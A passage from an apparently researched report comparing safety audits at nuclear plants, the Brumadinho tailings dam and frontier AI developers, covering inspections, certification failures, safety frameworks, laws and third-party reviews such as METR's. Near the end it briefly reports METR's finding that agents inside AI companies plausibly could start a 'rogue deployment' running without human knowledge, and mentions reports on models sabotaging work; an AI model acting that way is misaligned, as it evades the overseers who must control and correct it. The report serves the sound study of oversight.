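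The NRC then wanted to know whether other safety systems had similar faults. AEP (1998) said in a news release of 3 March that its short-term assessment had found nothing to suggest that other systems would not work. But an outside firm had carried out a Safety System Functional Inspection of the containment spray system early that year, and the firm's questions led AEP to declare the system inoperable.

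AEP later reviewed the 21 systems that mattered most to the plant's risk, examining calculations and procedures and walking through the plant. These reviews again found nothing that would stop a system from working. To check the reviews, AEP hired outside engineers to inspect the auxiliary feedwater system again. They finished in October 1998 and reported that the system itself was in good condition, but that faults in the systems connected to it raised doubts about whether it would work. An official told the NRC Commission that independent inspectors had found such problems wherever they had looked, while AEP's own reviewers had found none.

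The most expensive problem was in the ice condensers. In early 1998 NRC inspectors found that they contained damaged baskets and foreign material and had been poorly tested. Crews lifting a basket had sometimes pulled out only half of it because the screws had failed, and during the same shutdowns staff had found screw heads in the tank for melted ice, but nobody had connected the two. AEP had to melt all the ice, and on the first reactor it repaired or replaced about 85 per cent of the basket components. By November 1998 about a thousand extra people were working at the plant.

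The design inspection was not responsible for all of these findings. An official told the Commission that the discovery about the ice was not a direct result of it. A plant that is shut down, closely supervised and full of extra engineers will also produce more findings than one in normal operation. The NRC's later inspections of other ice condensers of the same type allow a rough check of this explanation. By November 1998 inspectors had finished at three other plants, where they also found dented baskets and blocked channels, but less damage than at Cook. Catawba was the only one where the problem was serious enough for the owner to shut down a reactor, because of blockage in one of 24 bays. Cook's ice condensers were apparently in worse condition than the others, so the extra scrutiny cannot have been the only reason for the findings.

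At the meeting, Jackson quoted the NRC staff's conclusion that the problems had resulted in "a lack of reasonable assurance" that emergency cooling and containment would have worked after a large pipe break. The systems might still have worked, but the staff didn't have enough evidence to be confident that they would.

### Davis-Besse in July 2000

By 2000 the NRC had replaced SALP with a programme that combines performance indicators with inspections and grades each finding by colour, from green for very low safety significance, through white and yellow, to red for the highest. No indicator measures whether a safety system's design is sound, so the NRC kept a regular inspection of one system, modelled on the older inspections.

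The first such inspection at Davis-Besse lasted from 10 to 28 July 2000. Four NRC inspectors and an electrical contractor examined the component cooling water system, which removes heat from pumps and other safety equipment. They studied the system's pumps and surge tank in particular detail. The tank serves both trains, the two duplicate halves of the system, so its failure could disable both. The NRC's *Davis-Besse* (2000) lists seven green findings.

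| What the inspectors found | Why the NRC rated the risk as very low |
|---|---|
| A calculation about low voltage on the grid left out motors that would start in an accident | A preliminary recalculation indicated that outside power would still be available |
| A calculation allowed the pumps to wear so far that their protection against low flow would not work | The pumps had not worn that far, and staff had left the protective valves open |
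| Nobody had analysed whether a vacuum could collapse the surge tank | A preliminary calculation indicated that the tank could withstand a complete vacuum |
| Nobody had analysed whether a burst tube in a cooler could overload the tank | A preliminary calculation indicated that the relief valve was large enough |
| After a change to the pump controls, staff had tested only a manual start | Later routine tests had shown that the pumps would start in an accident |
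| A test allowed a leak of about 76 litres a minute without any calculation to support the limit | The real leak was below 0.4 litres a minute, and a new calculation supported the limit |
| Nobody had checked the flow through the emergency refilling lines in more than 20 years | The situation that would require them was extremely unlikely, and another supply would probably be available |

The right-hand column justifies the low ratings, but the left-hand column is also informative. In six of the seven cases, recent tests or a new calculation indicated that the equipment would have worked, which the company had not known from its own design records. A grade based on risk measures how much danger a fault caused, so a plant with large safety margins can earn good grades despite careless engineering.

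The inspectors reported two further violations without giving them a colour. One concerned fire protection in the pump room, and the other concerned relays that cut power to a motor when they detect a fault. Engineers had installed new relays on several pumps, but the relays reacted to harmless surges of current and prevented the pumps from starting. The company had attributed the mistake to a lack of understanding of how such circuits behave, but it only added a time delay to the relays and did nothing to improve that understanding.

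### The corroded reactor head

In early 2002, severe corrosion was found in the reactor vessel head, the steel lid that closes the vessel. Boric acid, which the plant adds to the reactor's cooling water, had leaked and eaten into the metal. The owner, FirstEnergy, had to cut an opening in the containment to bring in a replacement head.

The July 2000 inspectors did not examine the vessel head, so they could not have seen the corrosion. Their criteria for choosing a system were unlikely to lead them to the head, which does not support several other systems and would not count as recently modified. The NRC had already given the plant considerable attention. Davis-Besse was one of the 16 plants that design teams had inspected by May 1998, and the team there had criticised the testing of certain valves. In 1997 the NRC spent more than 1,000 hours on engineering inspections at the plant, over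 twice the national median. Most of that effort concerned engineering documents, modifications and tests, whereas finding corrosion requires an inspector to look at the equipment itself.

Before the reactor could restart, FirstEnergy had to show that its safety systems worked. It first reviewed five systems in depth, including component cooling water, using a procedure similar to the one the NRC uses for its own system inspections. The NRC (2003), which followed up the reviews, reported that FirstEnergy's team found "insufficient assurance" that the component cooling water system could perform its safety functions. The team's doubts included the surge tank again, and whether the system could remove enough heat when the lake water that cools it was warmest. No document showed that the pump motors could start at the low voltage assumed in the design, and nobody had fully tested the devices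 meant to protect the pipes if a cooler tube burst.

The two teams applied different standards, so this result does not necessarily contradict the inspection in 2000. In July 2000 the plant was licensed to operate, and inspectors treated a missing calculation as minor if a quick new one gave a good result. In 2002 the plant was shut, and inspectors counted a missing calculation against it until somebody supplied one. The later team also had a wider brief and covered more of the system. The earlier inspectors may have been right that their findings carried little risk, but they had not concluded that the whole system worked.

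FirstEnergy chose the remaining systems by their contribution to risk. If *C* is the calculated frequency of core damage, and *C*₀ is what it would be if a given system never failed, the system's importance is

(*C* − *C*₀) / *C*.

Fifteen systems scored more than 1 per cent, and together their failures contributed to over 99 per cent of the calculated frequency of core damage. The five systems already reviewed were among them, so the company checked the calculations and tests for the other ten.

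FirstEnergy's reviewers judged five of the fifteen systems able to perform their safety functions, though one of these, auxiliary feedwater, still had significant issues to resolve before restart. They could not decide whether three electrical systems were able to do so. The other seven, including component cooling water, service water and the emergency diesel generators, fell short in at least one respect, though in one case this affected only a backup method. A company's own reviewers can therefore find serious faults, even though AEP's had not. The Davis-Besse reviewers followed a strict procedure, and a panel of senior engineers oversaw the checks on the last ten systems.

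The reviewers passed the high-pressure injection system, although engineers had warned two months earlier that its pumps might not cope with debris in water from the containment sump. The panel knew about the warning but left it out because other staff were already investigating it, so someone who read only the review's conclusion would have believed that the system worked. FirstEnergy later concluded that the system could not handle the debris and that the pumps would have to be modified or replaced.

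The reviews were least successful at detecting the weakness behind the corrosion. NRC inspectors and FirstEnergy's own investigators had concluded that the company's failure to correct known problems contributed significantly to it. The relays of July 2000 had been a small example of that failure. After the first five reviews, FirstEnergy looked for problems that might affect the whole plant. It generally flagged a topic if the reviews had found more than 25 faults, or if more than 5 per cent of the checks on it had found one. The teams had made 649 checks on corrective action and found 11 faults, or 1.7 per cent, so the company did not flag the topic.

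The NRC's inspectors called that conclusion erroneous. FirstEnergy explained that the teams had looked only at equipment problems in their own systems and had been told not to collect more examples of plant-wide problems that were already known. The inspectors accepted this. But the figure of 1.7 per cent could easily have reassured somebody who did not know how the teams had selected their cases and had not heard about the reactor head.

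## Brumadinho: a detailed audit of one dam that gave false assurance

Auditors at the Córrego do Feijão iron ore mine, near Brumadinho in Brazil, studied the dam that later failed, whereas the inspectors at Davis-Besse in 2000 did not look at the part of the reactor that was later found to be corroded. The dam, called Dam I, held back waste for the mining company Vale. In September 2018 a Brazilian subsidiary of TÜV SÜD, a testing and certification group based in Munich, certified it as stable. It collapsed on 25 January 2019, burying the mine's canteen and offices in mud and killing 270 people, most of them employees of the mine. According to Estado de Minas' *Ex-presidente da Vale volta a ser réu em ações pelo desastre* (2026), the families' association counts 272, because two of the women were pregnant.

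### The dam and its factor of safety

Tailings are the ground rock and water left after a mine separates out its ore. Builders raised Dam I in stages between 1976 and 2013, until it was 86 metres high. They used the upstream method, in which each new wall stands on tailings deposited earlier, so the dam rested partly on the waste it held back. The first wall had no internal drains, so the water level inside the dam was high, and it stayed high near the foot even after Vale stopped adding tailings in July 2016. *Report of the Expert Panel on the Technical Causes of the Failure* (Robertson, de Melo and colleagues, 2019) gives this history.

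The dam was a passive barrier, since nobody had to detect anything or act for it to work. Its main performance requirement, the verifiable standard an auditor can check, was a minimum factor of safety:

*F* = strength of the material along a possible slip surface / stress pushing it downhill.

If the factor of safety *F* falls below 1, the slope moves. Tailings get their strength mainly from friction between particles, and water pressure in the gaps reduces that friction. The strength is roughly (σ − *u*) tan φ, where σ is the pressure from the weight above, *u* is the water pressure and φ is the angle of friction. If σ is 500 kilopascals, *u* is 200 kilopascals and tan φ is 0.6, the strength is 180 kilopascals. With a downhill stress of 120 kilopascals, *F* is 180/120, or 1.5.

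Loose, wet tailings can lose this strength within seconds. When the tailings start to shear, their particles tend to pack more closely together, but the water between them cannot escape fast enough and takes on more of the load. If *u* jumps from 200 to 350 in the example, the strength falls to 90 and the factor of safety to 0.75, with no added weight. Engineers call this flow liquefaction. To account for it, they calculate one factor of safety for drained conditions, in which the water has time to escape, and another for undrained conditions, in which it does not.

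According to figures that have circulated since the first Brazilian inquiries, TÜV SÜD's engineers calculated a factor of safety of 1.09 for the undrained case, against an expected minimum of 1.3. At 1.3, the slope fails if its real strength is more than 23 per cent below the estimate, whereas at 1.09 an error of a little over 8 per cent is enough. That is a small margin for this dam, because Robertson and colleagues found that part of the variation in its calculated factors over the years came from engineers' differing assumptions about strength.

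Stability analyses had also given poor results before 2018. The designers of the fourth raising, completed in 1995, calculated safety factors below what they considered ideal and saw water seeping from the face of the dam. The designers of the sixth, completed in 2000, found safety factors lower than required. Both raisings were built anyway, and four more followed the sixth. The surviving design documents for the eighth contain no stability calculation.

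### What the auditors had to work with

In 2018 TÜV SÜD produced a detailed periodic safety review and technical safety audit of Dam I, and the expert panel later took its table of the dam's construction from the safety review. Other engineers had drilled into the dam, taken samples and measured its resistance in 2005, 2016 and 2018. The panel reviewed these measurements and found that they already indicated that the tailings were mostly loose and saturated, and that in some tests the material had lost strength abruptly. Gauges inside the dam had also recorded the high water level.

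The yearly audits were less reliable on seepage. According to anecdotal accounts, water had regularly seeped from the lower part of the dam since at least the fourth raising. Yet the audits after 2013 generally recorded no concern about seepage until 2018, when one changed its rating from "good practices" to "moderate noncompliance". The water measurements show no change that would explain the new rating. Robertson and colleagues think Vale had probably changed how it reported seepage, so the earlier audits were weak evidence that the dam was not seeping.

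Vale's instruments gave no warning either. Its survey markers, ground radar, internal movement sensors and more than a hundred water-pressure gauges showed no significant change, and drone footage from a week before the collapse showed no sign of distress. The slope came down in less than ten seconds, and 9.7 million cubic metres of material flowed out within five minutes. An alarm triggered by movement would have given the people in the canteen very little time. The best available warning was the calculated margin, which an auditor could have acted on months earlier.

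Nobody, including TÜV SÜD's engineers, could have calculated when the dam would fail. The panel needed new field tests and advanced laboratory work to explain the failure. It found that iron oxide had probably bonded the particles together, which made the tailings stiff but brittle. It concluded that slow internal movement under constant load, combined with a small loss of strength after heavy rain, was enough to bring down a dam that was already "marginally stable". A dam with a factor of safety of 1.09 may stand for years, and this one had stood for two and a half since the last tailings went in, but engineers require a larger margin because they cannot foresee every trigger.

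The panel's account is the best technical evidence available, though Vale says its outside lawyers hired the experts. The panel did not assess the responsibility of the company or individuals, according to The Chemical Engineer's *Several factors led to fatal Brazil dam collapse, reports expert panel*.

### From a low result to a signature

The audit therefore did find the weakness. The false assurance came when engineers turned a calculated safety factor of 1.09 into a declaration that the dam was stable. The declaration allowed only two answers, stable or not stable, and engineers could sign it as stable only by accepting a minimum below 1.3. Someone who saw only the signed form would not have known how close the dam was to the limit. With the calculation, they could at least have asked why the limit had been lowered.

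TÜV SÜD denies fault and says that its declarations complied with Brazilian law at the time. That may be correct, but if the law gave engineers discretion over the minimum safety margin for liquefaction, they could lawfully certify the dam with a margin that would have alarmed most of the people living below it.

A low result should also lead to action, either to strengthen the barrier or to protect people in another way. Vale did try to strengthen the dam by lowering the water inside it. It began considering long horizontal drains in late 2017, and its contractors started installing them in March 2018. The drains were meant to be 100 metres long, but most reached only about 60, and three of the first 13 produced little or no water. On 11 June 2018, while the contractors were drilling the fifteenth, the hole lost pressure and collapsed, mud ran out of it, and the water level in one nearby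 gauge rose by about 3.5 metres. Workers brought the leak under control, but Vale installed no more of these drains. When TÜV SÜD certified the dam in September, the main work to lower the water had been stopped for about three months. Vale kept improving the surface drainage and adding instruments, but it did not move the canteen and offices.

Vale's board set up an investigation committee led by the former Supreme Court judge Ellen Gracie. According to Jasi, in *Vale knew Brazil dam was unstable more than a decade before collapse*, the committee found that Vale had known of safety problems at the dam since 2003 and had known that a collapse could kill many people. It judged the steps Vale had taken to be limited and ineffective. Vale's general counsel replied that the report held "no new facts, nor surprises" (Engineering News, *Vale says 'no new facts' in internal report on deadly dam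 disaster*, 2020). Vale added that it was already addressing most of the subjects of the committee's recommendations. Only a summary of the report is public, so outsiders cannot check how the committee reached its judgement.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC, 2022) sued Vale for misleading investors. It alleged that Vale had manipulated dam safety audits since 2016 and obtained eight fraudulent stability certificates between February 2016 and October 2018. It also alleged that Vale knowingly used unreliable laboratory data, hid important information from its auditors, and removed auditors and firms who threatened its ability to get the certificates.

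Vale denied the allegations, according to Insurance Journal's *SEC Sues Brazilian Miner Vale Over ‘False and Misleading’ Claims About Safety* (2022). The case ended in March 2023 with a payment of $55.9 million, according to NYU's database entry *SEC v. Vale S.A*. The case never went to trial, so the claim that Vale replaced dissenting engineers remains an allegation in this case.

### The proceedings in Munich and Brazil

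Nobody disputes that TÜV SÜD's subsidiary certified the dam a few months before it collapsed. The courts have to decide who was responsible, and none of the main cases had reached a final judgment by early December 2026.

In Munich, more than 1,500 claimants are suing TÜV SÜD for over 600 million euros. According to Schebitz (2026), in *Dammbruch Brumadinho*, they argue that if the auditors had refused the declaration, the authorities would have evacuated communities and people would not have gone into the mine. An attempt to settle failed in 2021. The trial resumed on 2 December 2026 after a six-month break, with further hearings set for 3 and 10 December. According to Antenne Bayern's *Münchner Prozess um Dammbruch mit 270 Toten geht weiter*, the court summoned two Brazilian engineers and a German one. It mainly wants to find out what data the German engineer had and whether they were enough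 to judge the dam's stability. The witnesses include engineers who certified the dam, according to Nascimento (2026), in *Engenheiros que atestaram estabilidade de barragem da Vale em Brumadinho serão ouvidos*.

The legal question is whether the German parent company is responsible for what happened in Brazil. The court has commissioned technical reports, but they had not arrived by the week before the hearing, according to *Schadenersatzprozess gegen TÜV-Süd wegen Staudammbruch geht weiter*, a report by the Catholic news agency KNA.

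The claimants' argument about evacuation is plausible but hard to prove. If Vale did replace auditors who stood in its way, as the SEC alleged, a refusal by TÜV SÜD might have led to a new auditor instead of an evacuation. But the next firm would have found a recorded refusal hard to ignore, if Vale had shown it to them.

In Brazil, the criminal trial of employees of Vale and TÜV SÜD began in February 2026. On 2 June, Brazil's Superior Court of Justice reopened the cases against Vale's former president, Fábio Schvartsman, whom prosecutors accuse of aggravated homicide and environmental crimes. The judges found enough evidence for the cases to proceed but did not rule on his guilt. In Munich, prosecutors have been investigating a German TÜV SÜD manager since 2019 on suspicion of negligent homicide but have not brought charges. The time limit for prosecution runs out in January 2029, according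 to *Brumadinho-Dammbruch*, a press release from ECCHR, a human rights organisation that supports the complainants.

### What a review of governance could have caught

Vale chose and paid the auditors whose signature it needed. This arrangement is common in auditing and proves nothing about a particular engineer, but it gives the auditor a reason to look for a minimum standard that the dam can meet. A reviewer with a broader scope could have found the arrangement in the contracts without knowing anything about tailings.

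The same reviewer could have asked where Vale had written down the minimum factor of safety, who could change it, and whether anyone outside the project had to approve the change. If the engineer signing the declaration settled the figure while the client waited for the result, that was a serious weakness whatever the dam's condition. A list of the firms that had audited each dam, with their reasons for leaving, could have shown whether Vale tended to lose strict auditors. The reviewer could also have asked what Vale's rules required when a dam fell below the minimum, including who had the authority to move people out of the canteen.

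Reviewers who looked only at results could easily have missed all of this. Vale told investors that 100 per cent of its dams had certificates of stability. A reviewer who checked that figure against the signed forms would have found it accurate but learned nothing about the safety margins on which the certificates were based.

Somebody had to examine the dam to learn whether the laboratory data were sound and how high the water stood, because governance documents would not have shown either. A governance review might also have missed deliberate concealment, if there was any, because a company that withholds test results from its technical auditors can withhold correspondence from other reviewers. But most of the faults that turned a low result into a reassuring certificate lay in the rules and relationships around the audit. This makes Brumadinho the reverse of Texas City, where broad reviews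 had found the main problems in management and a deep audit was needed to find the broken alarm.

### Independent review under the 2020 standard

After the collapse, the mining industry's main international council, the United Nations Environment Programme and a network of investors jointly commissioned the *Global Industry Standard on Tailings Management*, which was published in August 2020. It requires operators to appoint an Independent Tailings Review Board for any dam whose failure would have very high or extreme consequences. The board is a group of outside specialists who advise on the dam throughout its life. For other dams, a single senior reviewer can do this work.

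The standard separately requires an independent Dam Safety Review at least every five years for the two most dangerous classes of dam and every ten years for the others. The same contractor may not do two consecutive reviews, and reviewers must certify in writing that they follow good practice in avoiding conflicts of interest. An Engineer of Record takes continuing responsibility for whether the dam matches its design. According to Mining Weekly, the increased independent engineering oversight covers every stage of a dam's life.

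Some of these rules directly address the faults at Brumadinho. A standing board can see a factor of safety fall from one year to the next and object if the required minimum is lowered too. The standard also requires conservative design criteria for brittle materials regardless of what might trigger a failure, so an operator cannot defend a small safety margin by arguing that no trigger is likely. It does not set a single minimum factor of safety for all dams.

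Old dams are a harder problem because nobody can put drains under a wall built in 1976. Adams (2020), in *A global, standard approach to tailings, finally!*, explains that the Engineer of Record may conclude that an existing dam cannot be upgraded to the strictest design criteria, but independent reviewers must examine this conclusion. At Dam I, such a rule would have required a second opinion when the owner had much to gain from a favourable one.

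The operator still selects and pays the reviewers. Changing contractors after each safety review keeps a firm from becoming too close to its client, but it also removes strict firms without anyone having to dismiss them. The campaign group MiningWatch Canada makes a broader criticism, that the standard does not make safety its explicit guiding principle, and warns that cost will otherwise continue to drive decisions.

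Members of the industry council promised to apply the standard to their most dangerous dams by August 2023. The council issued protocols for checking conformity, and the standard's backers planned a separate institute to oversee third-party verification. Some tailings specialists have warned companies against treating conformity as the goal. An assessor can confirm from an appointment letter that a review board exists, but has to read the board's advice and the operator's replies to learn whether anyone has again accepted a safety factor as low as 1.09.

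## What broad reviews of AI developers check

At Brumadinho, the dam was certified despite a low safety factor mostly because of weaknesses in the rules around the audit, such as who set the minimum and who chose the auditor. Reviews of AI developers usually begin with such rules, because these are what the companies publish. After a government summit in Seoul in 2024, twelve developers published safety frameworks, which are policies on managing catastrophic risks from their most capable ("frontier") models. A framework typically names the capabilities that would make a model dangerous, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon, and describes the safeguards the company will apply once a model has them. It may also state when the company would pause development and who decides.

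Outsiders can score these documents without the company's help. A reviewer needs records and interviews to find out whether staff follow the documents, and someone has to test a safeguard to see if it works.

### Scoring the published frameworks

Six researchers at SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management, produced the most detailed scoring. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores all twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from practices in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It gives the supporting quotation, the reasoning and a suggested improvement for each of the 780 scores. Anthropic scored highest, with 34 per cent, and Cohere lowest, with 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent.

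Several criteria cover what Norway's regulator would call a performance requirement. Under these criteria, a company should state the most risk it will accept, as a probability and a severity of harm. It should also pair a measurable sign of danger with a measurable standard that the safeguard must meet once that sign reaches a set level. Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining the risk it will accept. Many thresholds use words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition, which would also hamper a deep auditor.

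A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would score 54 per cent, which Stelling and colleagues take as a sign that higher scores are feasible. The figure probably overstates the industry's best practice somewhat, because scoring involves judgement and the highest of twelve scores on a criterion will often be one where the scorers were generous. The gap between the median and this combined best is widest for governance (20 against 75 per cent), perhaps because companies can copy governance from older industries, while methods for analysing AI risk are still being developed.

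All of this evidence comes from published documents. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that commitments may not reflect what companies do, and that they scored whether a commitment was present, not how good it was. A company with careful staff and a vague framework would score badly. The scores also go out of date as companies revise their frameworks. According to *A Safety-Claim Audit Framework for Frontier AI Documentation*, Anthropic's framework had reached version 3.3 by May 2026, so the 34 per cent score applies to an earlier version.

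The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, grades companies on more than their frameworks. Its index has also covered practices such as how well companies test their models and how much they disclose. Its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) credits Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI with fuller frameworks than before but concludes that the frameworks "have weak teeth". Some lack numerical thresholds, genuinely independent audits or a clear statement of who decides. The main complaints had hardly changed since the SaferAI study half a year earlier, although companies had published several new versions of their frameworks in that time.

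### Internal audit

An internal audit function is a team that checks a company's risk management and reports to the board, separately from the people who run it. Stelling and colleagues treat it as a normal part of risk governance, because in other industries it helps keep commercial pressure from overriding safety. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero for internal audit. The median score for having an executive risk officer was also zero, and only Anthropic described a similar post in detail.

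Some of this may soon change. Six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) have made voluntary pledges to the White House, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). They promised to form internal teams to monitor model safety by 31 December 2026. By the end of January they are to have minimum internal standards for technical safety controls, and they will aim to convene an independent board committee to review compliance.

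Internal auditors can see confidential material that a company would withhold from outsiders, and they can return every month, but they can still miss faults. At D.C. Cook, the owner's reviewers passed systems in which outside engineers kept finding faults, while at Davis-Besse a strict procedure helped the owner's reviewers find serious ones. One remedy is to let outsiders read the internal reviewers' work. In a 2025 pilot, Anthropic gave METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, an unredacted draft of an internal team's review of the company's report on sabotage by its own models.

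### What the law requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework that also covers models they use only internally. A developer that violates its own framework can be fined up to $1 million, although Stelling and colleagues consider it legally unclear what counts as a violation. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, says the approach lets companies design and disclose their own risk management and gives government bodies the power to verify their claims.

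New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The legislature replaced the original text with one closer to California's law. Developers must have a framework and review it at least once a year, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that large developers must register with the state by the day the law takes effect, and that the attorney general has set up a unit to enforce it.

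Neither state requires an independent audit, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) confirms.

The European Union's AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks. Providers can show that they comply by signing a voluntary code of practice and giving the EU's AI Office a framework that meets its criteria. The code's safety and security chapter goes further on outside assessment than the two American laws. Signatories commit to having qualified independent evaluators test a model, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe enough or the company has searched early and found nobody suitable. This duty covers tests of the model, not an audit of the company. The chapter also asks companies to assign someone to give the board internal assurance about risk management, with outside assurance where appropriate.

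Illinois is the first American state to require an audit. Governor JB Pritzker signed its law in July 2026, and the audit duty begins on 1 January 2028 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue to hire an independent third party every year to audit its compliance with the section that obliges it to write, publish and follow a framework.

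The auditor receives all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes. The developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may restrict note-taking. The auditor's report must state whether the developer has "substantially complied", describe material deviations, and assess internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible have real authority. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days.

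The act deals with part of what went wrong at Brumadinho. The developer and the auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee may not depend on the result. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, and the provisions on audits do not prohibit it from replacing an auditor who has written an unfavourable report.

The depth of an Illinois audit will depend largely on the developer's own framework. If a company promises to block at least a stated share of dangerous requests in a specified test, the auditor has to examine the test results and may want to repeat the test. If it promises only "appropriate" safeguards, a record of a meeting at which managers judged the safeguards appropriate could be enough. A vague framework is therefore easier to comply with, and an annual audit could give companies a reason to keep theirs vague. The act partly counters this by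 requiring developers to publish and justify material changes to their frameworks.

No developer has to undergo an Illinois audit before 2028, and the act lets developers comply through federal rules instead if the state has designated those rules as equivalent. Under the White House agreement, all six companies have promised to hire an external auditor sooner, by 31 December 2026, but Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

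### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR's reviews are the closest thing so far to completed third-party audits of a developer. They examine particular risk assessments, so none shows whether a company complied with its whole framework.

Most of this work is what the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, calls confirmatory assessment, in which an outsider examines how a company carried out its own assessment and whether the conclusions follow. *Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), published by the Forum, distinguishes this from an assessment that applies independent methods. The report does not cover broader auditing or compliance with regulations.

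METR's 2025 pilot shows how much such a review can depend on the company's word. METR read internal documents and sample data, but it also asked Anthropic to complete a checklist confirming assumptions that METR's assessment would rest on, and it could not publish the answers.

METR (2026) reviewed part of the February 2026 risk report in which Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research and development. METR found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model, but the sample was small, the answer options were coarse, and earlier METR research had shown that people answer such questions poorly. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as negative. More fundamentally, it had overlooked the possibility that AI might greatly accelerate research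 before automating it fully.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, based on its own tests of the model and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field of research. It would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. The NRC's staff drew a similar distinction about the cooling systems at D.C. Cook.

Reviewers can also start from a danger and look for it at several companies. For its first Frontier Risk Report, METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and to some non-public information about how the companies used them. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) gives the main conclusion, that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge. A scorer who read only the companies'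 frameworks could not have reached this finding. METR also studied the companies' monitoring, so its review comes closer to testing whether a safeguard works.

Access increased again in October 2026, when six METR employees began working in Anthropic's offices with company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). In November METR published an assessment of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, along with its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covered the August risk report. In the review, METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold. This disagreement matters because a framework ties a company's obligations to thresholds.

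Readers cannot check the reasoning behind METR's assessment of Anthropic's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers move faster. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, and could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the missing material. These disclosures are much better than none, but the public still has to trust METR's judgment of the redacted evidence.

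### Who controls the evaluators

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators need expertise and independence, and should not hold equity in the company they evaluate. Anthropic's partnership with the consultancy Accenture makes independence harder to judge. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years, and Accenture also earns money by helping businesses use AI. A regulator in Illinois might reasonably ask whether such a partner could serve as the statutory auditor, though these ties do not make Accenture's evaluators unreliable. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them.

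Control over publication has been the sharper dispute. Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026) summarises a Reuters report that both companies had sought to control what outside auditors published. Anthropic acknowledged that it approved reports from new evaluators, and OpenAI defended cuts as protecting confidential information. In late 2025, OpenAI already had the final say over which parts of evaluators' reports appeared in the documents it releases with its models, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025). Companies have legitimate secrets, including some that would help an attacker, but an outsider cannot tell whether a redaction hides a secret or something embarrassing unless the evaluator is allowed to describe the redaction.

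### The proposal for frontier AI auditing

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets out the fullest plan for going beyond these arrangements. Under the plan, auditors would verify a company's safety and security claims and judge its practices against its own policies, the law and industry standards. Some contributors work for organisations that already assess AI systems, such as METR, so they know the practical obstacles and also stand to gain from more demand for audits.

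Auditors would review the whole organisation, looking at software, computing hardware and governance together. They would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by models, information security, and social harms such as addiction to AI. Brundage and colleagues warn against "abstraction errors", in which someone draws conclusions about the entire system from a careful evaluation of one component. For example, a model can pass every test and still cause harm if thieves steal it or if staff use an untested version internally.

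The proposal grades audits by four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs:

| Level | Access and reliance on the company | What the auditors can conclude | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Auditors rely heavily on information the company provides | Mainly the properties of a particular system | The best of current practice; recommended for all frontier developers |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information and less reliance on the company's statements | A fuller view of risks across the company | Near-term goal for the leading developers |
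| AAL-3 | Enough access to take still fewer assumptions for granted | Conclusions across the relevant systems, processes and risks | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough access to detect a company that is trying to deceive | No materially significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

Depending on the level and scope of the audit, auditors may need to interview staff and examine a model's internals, the training process, the allocation of computing power and decision records. Some of this material is too sensitive to leave the developer's premises. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a few members of the audit team could read it on site under a strict confidentiality agreement, or that an AI system could summarise it for them.

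They also want to stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and propose waiting periods for people who move between developers and audit firms. A non-profit body would oversee the auditors under government-approved standards and could revoke their accreditation. Since an AI system can change within days, auditors should state the conditions under which each finding holds, and the finding should lapse automatically when those conditions change. Auditors would examine governance periodically, review major releases and incidents as they happen, and use automated monitoring for fast-changing systems.

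METR's access at Anthropic seems closer to AAL-2 than to AAL-1, but METR used it for only one category of risk. The scale combines how much the auditors verify for themselves with how much of the company they cover, although the two can vary independently. A deep audit of one safeguard might involve very little trust in the company and still leave the rest of the company unexamined, so it has no obvious place among the four levels. Brundage and colleagues accept that individual audits may focus on particular areas, provided that audits as a whole cover everything.

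### Documents, processes and functions

The switch at Buncefield could pass checks of its documents and test schedule and still fail to work. Reviews of AI developers differ in which of these checks they make.

| Review | Does a document exist? | Do people follow the process? | Does the safeguard work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework scoring by Stelling and colleagues | Yes | No | No |
| Summer 2026 index of the Future of Life Institute | Yes | Partly, where companies disclose what they do | Rarely |
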